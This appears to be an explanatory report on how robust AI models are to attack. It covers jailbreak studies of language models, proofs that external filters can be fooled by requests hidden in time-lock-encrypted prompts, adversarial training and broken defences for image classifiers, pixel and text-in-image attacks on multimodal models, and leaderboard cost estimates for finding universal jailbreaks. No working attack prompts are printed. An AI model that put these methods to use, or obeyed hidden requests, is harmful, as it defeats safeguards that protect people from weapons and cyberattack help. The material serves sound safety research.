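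Galisai and colleagues tested how often models still refuse harmful requests written in unfamiliar styles. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests from a standard benchmark in several literary and scholarly styles, keeping the aim the same. They sent each version to 31 leading models as a single message, without tailoring it to the model. The share of responses judged unsafe was 3.84% for the original requests and about 55% for the rewritten ones. For the rewritten requests, the share ranged from about 17% for Anthropic's models to over 65% for those of several other developers.

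Mismatched generalisation would predict this gap. But the rewritten prompts also gave the model a demanding textual analysis task, so competing objectives may have contributed, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The 55% figure also somewhat overstates the practical danger, since a response could count as unsafe for engaging with a harmful request even if its advice was of little use.

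Refusal training may also be shallow. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as recounted in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). If an answer opens with an apology, the most likely continuation is a refusal. If it opens as though the model were complying, the remaining tokens come from probabilities that safety training has barely changed. If training cut the chance of a compliant opening from 90% to 0.1% and did nothing else, an attack that restored the opening would also restore the rest of the harmful answer.

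Ball and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that a common training method taught a model to avoid toxic output without removing what it had learned in pre-training. Shallow training would also worsen the problem of competing objectives, because once a model has begun to comply, finishing the answer is the more coherent continuation.

### What theory rules out

These explanations leave open whether better training could fix the problem. Ball and colleagues instead prove limits on filters, which check a model's inputs or outputs from outside. Their main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model, cannot see inside it, and must let ordinary prompts through. For some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

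The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two primes, which are enormous in real puzzles, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, an outsider has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that the answer equals 2⁴.

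In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like a string of random digits. Language models use random digits to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can feed in the encrypted string and generate an innocent-looking prompt that carries the request in its choice of words. The target model recovers the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A faster filter runs out of time before it can solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues extend the result to other settings:

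| Setting | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and model share no secret | Time-lock puzzles exist | Prompt filters much faster than the model |
| Attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All prompt filters that run in polynomial time |
| Model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All prompt filters that run in polynomial time |
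| Filter checks outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient output filters, even ones slower than the model |

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, a famous open problem. Any fast way to factor n would break the puzzle described above, and a large quantum computer could factor n quickly. Ball and colleagues note that newer puzzles rely instead on a problem called learning with errors, which may withstand quantum computers. The assumption that one-way functions exist is safer, because breaking one cipher does not refute it as long as some other one-way function exists. The part of the result about hiding a single request needs no assumption, because an attacker who shares a long enough random key with the model can use a one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing power can break.

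The larger limitation is that the theorems apply to models built specially to find and obey hidden requests. They do not show that an ordinary chatbot would do so, or that filters are useless against ordinary attackers. For output filters, the proof also relies on a specially constructed definition of harm. Ball and colleagues admit that their models are contrived, but reply that contrived flaws in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. Their argument is strongest when the model itself is untrustworthy, perhaps because someone has tampered with it or it is misaligned.

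The theorems do not cover safeguards that read a model's weights or internal activity, and the main theorem does not cover a prompt filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues suggest that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. They conclude that judgement about harm cannot be left to something outside the model.

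## How robust are models that read images?

The theorems about filters don't settle how robust the model itself can become through training. Image classifiers have the longest record on this question because researchers have tested them under the same rules for years. In the most common test, an attacker who knows all the model's weights may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Under such attacks, the best classifier in the main public ranking labels about 74% of small photographs correctly, while an ordinary classifier labels none correctly.

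### Adversarial training

The leading models in that ranking all rely on adversarial training. It looks for the weights θ that minimise Mądry and colleagues' worst-case loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

Nobody can find the exact minimum or maximum for a large network, so the algorithm alternates between approximate solutions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the top-ranked model roughly as follows:

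1. Take a batch of training images and change each pixel by a random amount of at most 8.
2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether a slight increase in brightness would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel ends up more than 8 from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every image has gone through ten rounds.
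5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then start again with a new batch.

Steps 1 to 4 are the inner search for the worst change, and step 5 is the outer update of the weights. Researchers call the search projected gradient descent. Each round computes

δₜ = proj( δₜ₋₁ + α × sign(∇L) )

Here α is the step size, sign(∇L) is +1 or −1 for each pixel, and proj enforces the limit. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the random change takes it to 103. If extra brightness keeps raising the loss, the search moves the pixel to 105, 107 and then 108, where it stays.

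The algorithm has to find new attacks for every batch because the weights keep changing. A network trained only on a fixed set of altered images could learn to handle those and remain vulnerable to others. The ten rounds make each training step take about nine times as much computation as normal. Robustness also takes a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to produce 300 million more for their best model.

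### Broken defences and a shared test

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most failed once someone designed an attack for them. Talluri describes how Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a popular early defence, and how Athalye and colleagues then broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference.

A common reason for these failures is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a network rounds its scores to whole numbers. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the scores unchanged, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it makes no progress, but a slightly larger change might still flip the label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore argues that attacks not adapted to a defence are of very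 limited use in evaluating it.

Adapting an attack takes skill, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. In 2020, Croce and Hein addressed both problems with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. One of the four uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

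RobustBench publicly ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger reported attack. The table shows how the best CIFAR-10 result at the 8/255 limit has improved.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

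The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' original model, which has stayed robust through eight years of new attacks. Some later defences have done much worse. One from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks transferred from a related network reduced that to 64.20%. Several entries near the bottom of the ranking have robust accuracy below 1%.

### The best models in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 models on four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

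The 75.28% figure is probably too high. It belongs to a version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. RobustBench also lists the result of an adaptive attack, which replaces the added operation with a smoother approximation when it calculates gradients. Under that attack, robust accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly less than the network had without MeanSparse. The same thing happened to two other networks, one of them on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

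| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case, the operation seemed to help by one or two points until someone adapted the attack to it. The record for CIFAR-10 is therefore still 73.71%, from 2024. RobustBench lists no newer CIFAR-10 model, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first.

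ImageNet is a harder test, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually allow the attacker only half as much change, 4/255. Bunzel's most robust ImageNet model has 78.8% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, compared with 91.0% clean accuracy for the best ordinary model. The robust model also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may be a little too high.

A better ImageNet result already existed outside that list. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a model of a billion weights, about five times the size of the previous largest, and a training set of about a billion web images. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished with full-size images and a three-step attack. In a smaller trial, shrinking the images cut computation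 by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about 6.4% of unaltered photographs, nearly 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. Adversarial training accounts for only part of this gap. The best ordinary models often use newer designs, so they would probably be more accurate than the robust ones even if the robust ones had not been trained against attacks.

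Bunzel therefore also compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design, or the closest one with a published accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models are, on average, on unaltered images.

| Benchmark | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind an ordinary model of matching design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 29.5 | 17.5 |
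| ImageNet (4/255) | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an exact match for all 30 models. Across all the rankings, about half of the matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel compares one large network common among robust models with a smaller related network, which may make the accuracy gap look smaller than it is. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points, but that figure is based on ten models.

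These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. Developers can also trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with the top-ranked model, it is 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images and 4 points less accurate under attack.

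### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect generated images, the main one simplifies to

L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

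L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. E corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas were useful for smaller predictions. They implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues then used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third the size of the previous leader, and it was about one point more robust. The prediction of a ceiling is much less certain because it extrapolates far beyond existing models. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI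 chips of the time.

To see why there might be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered test images, out of 10,000, that their best model misclassified. Three people classified about 64% of these correctly on average. If people would have classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In some, the attack had produced a convincing example of another class. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

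The test was very small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The 90.46% figure assumes that they would have classified perfectly 7,371 images they never saw, so it is closer to an upper estimate than a measurement. Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that the attack targeted the network, not people. An attack aimed at human vision might have fooled the participants more often. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could be a coincidence. The more convincing finding is that some of the "errors" in this benchmark are reasonable answers to pictures that have really changed, so 100% is the wrong target.

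Robust image classifiers do not necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

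The result near 50% shows only that people did not consistently side with any one of the four classifiers. The average across the four had to be 50%, because on every picture one of the two classifiers matched the person's choice and the other did not. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore share some features of human vision, but resisting small pixel changes does not make them classify unfamiliar pictures as people would.

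### Certified robustness

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies above, but not one that comes with a certificate. For large networks, the most widely used way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues. It works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image, perhaps 1,000, and add different random noise to each.
2. Have a network that has trained on noisy images classify every copy.
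3. Answer with the label that wins the most votes.

A small change to the original image slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot change much, whatever the network does. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change here is the ordinary length that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

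Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the model labels all 1,000 copies "dog". By the rule of three, the true share of "dog" votes is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is about 0.69. A change of length 0.25 could reduce the share to 96% at worst, and only a change of length 0.69 or more could reduce it to half.

This guarantee requires running the network 1,000 times to classify a single picture. More noise raises R for a given share of votes, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. The guarantee also measures change differently from the RobustBench test. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing every one of them by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, far more than the 0.69 guaranteed in the example. That guarantee covers such an even change only up to about 3/255 per number.

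Other certificates track the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and can cover the 8/255 limit directly. RobustBench includes one small network with a proof of this kind. Its proven accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the rate of the leading models. The programs that produce such proofs can also contain bugs, and Talluri cites a study by He and colleagues that found some in three established programs.

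### Other kinds of change

Adversarial training does not teach a network to ignore changes outside S, the permitted set. Tinting a photograph slightly orange can change thousands of pixels by more than 8, although people can still see what the photograph shows.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested how far this kind of training carries over. They further trained a standard ImageNet classifier with semi-transparent coloured patterns laid over half of the images. The classifier became better at classifying images covered by patterns with new shapes, but not by patterns with new colours. Six people who tried a simpler version of the task, with ten possible answers, scored above 93% even with the most opaque patterns.

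Models are less robust when an attacker can choose among several ways to change an image. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved over time, but the models did worse than random guessing if the attacker could pick the most damaging attack. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker pushes the model towards wrong answers.

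Robustness to one kind of change carries over somewhat to closely related kinds. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-weight model only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, then tested it against attacks that limit the total length of the change or the sum of the changes across all pixels. It beat the previous best models with the same kind of training by about 14 and 13 points, respectively. Larger models and more data therefore seem to help against similar attacks, but these tests covered only small changes to pixel values, not new colours or objects.

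### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Because adversarial training is expensive and covers only chosen changes, researchers keep looking for alternatives. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed one of the most promising. The name refers to combining many judgements about one image:

1. The defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise and small shifts to them, and gives them all to the network at once. This loosely imitates the small, constant movements of the human eye.
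2. It reads a prediction from many of the network's layers as well as from the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves earlier layers still seeing a dog.
3. It combines these predictions using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer that is unusually confident.

They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without any adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, both records at the time. They also noticed that attacks on the model changed images in ways people could interpret. For instance, an attack meant to make the model classify an image as a cat tended to add something that looked like a cat. They proposed that models with this property will usually be robust.

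Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that much of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The random noise made the loss jump up and down between nearby images, and CrossMax hid the gradient further. They trained their own copies of the defence with its published code and adapted their attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell as follows:

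| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack a version without CrossMax, then transfer the result | 32.6% |
| Also average the gradient over many random draws | 27.5% |
| Also use more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Combining this with a second attack cut robust accuracy to 10.9%, and to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The final attack used up to 400 steps with 100 random draws each, or up to 40,000 gradient calculations per image. That is much more than a standard test requires, but every technique in the attack was already public.

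Fort found a bug in the first version of this evaluation that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed. The corrected results still refute most of the original claim, although they come from only 100 test images per dataset. They don't test the part of the claim about larger models with adversarial training, which reached 78% and 51%, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models. The defence keeps a little robustness, since an ordinary network would score about 0%. But interpretable attacks turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, and Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had misled people in the same way.

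### Language models that accept images

Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text. Typically, a network called an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, which the language model processes along with the user's words. Attackers can therefore manipulate the picture as well as the text, and the picture is in some respects easier to manipulate because pixel values, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. Attackers can use the same search methods that make a classifier mislabel a dog to look for pixels that make a language model more likely to comply with a harmful request.

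Researchers at Florida International University used a method called JaiLIP to alter pictures by amounts too small to notice. They showed the pictures to BLIP-2, an open model from 2023 that answers questions about images. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that the altered pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. In one case, an altered picture of a traffic light led the model to explain how to run a red light without getting a ticket.

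The university's article does not give the starting rate, so the doubling is hard to interpret. BLIP-2 is also much weaker than the leading models of 2026 and had far less safety training. The result is most relevant to small open models, which the researchers note are popular with small businesses. An attacker can download such a model and tune a picture against it for as long as they like.

The weights of leading commercial models are secret, so an attacker usually has to make the picture on another model and hope it transfers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported some success with this in 2024. They searched for changes at several resolutions at once, which produced broader patterns and less of the fine noise that tends to fool only one network. Pictures they made with openly available image encoders misled large commercial models, including GPT-4. They describe these attacks as early versions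 of jailbreaks. But making a model misread a picture is easier than making it give detailed harmful advice, so these results do not imply that the same method could produce such advice.

Putting text inside a picture is a much simpler kind of attack. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and the company's image model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Today's models read text in pictures well, so a user can put a request in a picture instead of typing it, and a third party can hide instructions in one. If refusal training consists mostly of typed requests, it may not carry over fully to requests in pictures, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation. These attacks probably transfer between models more easily than pixel changes do, because they rely on the models' shared ability to read rather than on the quirks of one encoder.

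Adversarial training can make the image encoder more robust with a moderate amount of computation. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) applied it to versions of CLIP, using image captions written by another AI model. Training the larger version took about six days on four A100 chips. The paper also found that attacks were much stronger when they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, probably because rounding hides small differences in the gradient. Testing with the faster 16-bit format can therefore make an encoder look more robust than it is.

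## How hard is it to jailbreak today's language models?

The difficulty depends heavily on the model. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried the same set of well-known techniques on four leading commercial models. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of less than $300 each, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But attacks that adapt to a model's refusals have drawn harmful answers from Fable 5, and experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have jailbroken every system they tried.

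Language models have no equivalent of RobustBench, which tests every model against the same attacks under the same limits. Published jailbreak success rates range from less than 0.1% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested how well models resist jailbreak techniques that anyone could find. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them so they did not depend on exact wordings that developers had already blocked. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) built from techniques that tend to work.

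The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half stated a harmful purpose openly, and the other half were technical questions chosen to have little or no legitimate use. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team worked in three rounds:

1. They tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least half.
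2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

A combination that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first round, so this shortcut should have missed few universal jailbreaks.

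| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any model. Random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same domains, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

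Grok 4.5 sometimes helped without a jailbreak. When the team sent each request ten times without disguise, Grok gave real help at least once on 15 of the 180 technical requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on one request each, and Fable 5 on none.

An automated judge decided whether each answer gave relevant, usable help. When the team checked it against human labels on 600 answers, it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the judge misses successes evenly, a combination that works on 90% of requests will score only about 69%, and it would need to work on about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The misses are less likely to explain the zeros, since people who read 200 answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, found no successful jailbreaks.

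### Estimating the cost

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, which Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing the money they spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 imply a total of about $3,700. Grok's average for cyberattacks alone was $24, according to FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The $58 figure covers jailbreaks that are universal in at least one domain, and random search found none for biology on any of the four models. FAR.AI therefore goes too far when it writes in the same statement that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain it tested.

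A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, but has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who takes combinations one at a time, tries each on 8 requests, and continues to 103 requests only if at least half of the first 8 work. The expected cost is roughly

cost per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10, one combination in ten passes the quick check, and one in 50 is universal. The quick check takes 8 attempts, and a combination that passes gets 95 more, so the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average. Going through 50 combinations takes 875 attempts and costs $87.50. Without the quick check, the same search would take 5,150 attempts and cost $515. The full formula gives a higher cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because the attacker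 then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

Excluding biology, a universal jailbreak made with this method costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. All these estimates cover only the developer's usage fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They don't include the attacker's time or the risk of losing an account.

The $14,000 bound comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, then with 95% confidence at most about 3 in 1,000 of all such combinations are, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues calculate that this many attempts would cost $14,200. They report the same amount wherever they found no universal combination, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the bound depends on the size of the test and can't be used to rank the unbroken models. It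 also applies only to someone who searches this collection at random, and a more skilled attacker might pay much less.

### The model or its filters?

Timm and colleagues tested complete products through the developers' own interfaces, with whatever filters the developers had switched on. They also recorded how often the interface blocked a plain harmful request before the model answered. The table gives the results for the technical requests.

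| Model | Biological | Chemical | Cyberattacks | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 2.8% | 80.6% | 5.6% | 19.9% |

Biology is the only domain where all four products blocked most requests, and the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini. This suggests that filters were responsible for much of the resistance to jailbreaks there. Fable 5's filters stopped every plain request in every domain, so the test provides little evidence about the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface let through nearly all the chemical and explosives requests, yet no jailbreak was universal in those domains either. The model's own refusals may have stopped the attacks, or OpenAI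 may have caught them with checks on the model's reasoning and answers.

Filters also change. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned from a suspension with a new filter about two weeks before FAR.AI tested it. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The July biology result therefore comes from a configuration that Anthropic no longer uses.

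### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used the same collection of techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if attackers can't reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks by using the known techniques or any easily discovered combination of them. FAR.AI argues that developers can meet the standard with defences that competitors have publicly described and already use, such as monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. It recommends several independent layers of defence, so that one can catch attacks that another misses.

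Failing this standard is more informative than passing it. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, made the same point in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The team used only static attacks because running adaptive ones for every combination would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

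Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks could make a model less capable, which would limit the damage, but they cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues that found this effect disappearing as models improve.

### Attacks that adapt

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested adaptive attacks on three of Anthropic's models. The 7,826 harmful requests ranged from insults and misinformation to malware and child abuse. An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved. In the strongest attack, a tree search, this attacker model wrote several prompts, kept the most promising and revised them based on the replies. A simpler attack sent one persuasive rewrite of the request and used no feedback. Franco counted an attack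 as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| The two attacks above, combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

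The newest model did worst on the attacks that all three faced. Part of the difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco is therefore more confident in the direction of the change than in its size. The gap was much larger for persuasion than for tree search, and a stronger attacker alone would not obviously explain that.

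Fable 5 did better under tree search largely because it often didn't answer. It replied to only 56.1% of attempts across the two shared attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The same adjustment barely changes the persuasion rates, which become 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5%, in the same order. Some of the empty replies may have come from filters, given how often Fable 5's interface blocked requests in FAR.AI's test.

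Attacks also succeeded more often in some categories than the overall rates indicate. Across the two shared attacks, Fable 5.1 gave help with psychological manipulation in 45.6% of attempts. Opus 4.8's worst category was phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded, though the two Fable models almost never failed in that category. Fable 5's worst category was misinformation, at 21.7%.

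These results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks. If 20 prompts each worked on a different 5% of requests, an attacker who tried them all would get an answer to every request, even though no single prompt would come close to the 75% threshold. An attacker who needs only one question answered may therefore succeed against a model that has no known universal jailbreak.

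Adaptive attacks have succeeded far more often against less protected models. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested ten open-weight models on the same 100 harmful requests. For each request, the attacker ran up to six parallel conversations of up to five turns and changed its strategy in response to the model's resistance. Six models gave fully harmful answers to 96–100% of the requests, and the other four to 42–78%.

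Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, was the most resistant of the ten models. Attacks succeeded on 42% of requests, compared with 97% for the standard Kimi K2. Young credits the reasoning, but the two are separate releases, so differences in training may also have contributed. The rates may be slightly too high overall, because DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, and it called more answers harmful than a second judge did. DeepSeek V3.1 was also one of the models under attack.

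### Why the success rates differ

The studies use the same phrase, "attack success rate", for different quantities.

| Study | What counts as one trial | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | One random combination of techniques, tried on a set of requests | Usable help on at least 75% of a domain's requests | 0% to 6.3% |
| Franco | One request, attacked by tree search or one persuasive message | Four of five judges call the answer harmful | 2.72% to 8.19% |
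| Galisai and colleagues | One rewritten request, sent once | Two of three judges call the answer unsafe | About 17% to over 65%, by developer |
| Young | One request, attacked in up to six conversations | One judge gives the maximum harm score | 42% to 100% |

The same model can look strong or weak depending only on what a study counts as a successful attack. Young counted a request as broken if any of up to six conversations succeeded. If each conversation independently had a 40% chance of success, 95% of requests would count as broken. Timm and colleagues made the attacker's task much harder by requiring one combination to work on dozens of different requests.

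The choice of judge affects the measured success rate almost as much. Of the same 6,840 apparent successes, the strictest of Franco's five judges confirmed 20.0% and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. The combined rate for Opus 4.8 would be 10.39% if one vote out of five were enough, and 1.37% if all five judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 looks less robust than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but more robust when three or more are required. Fable 5 comes out best under every rule.

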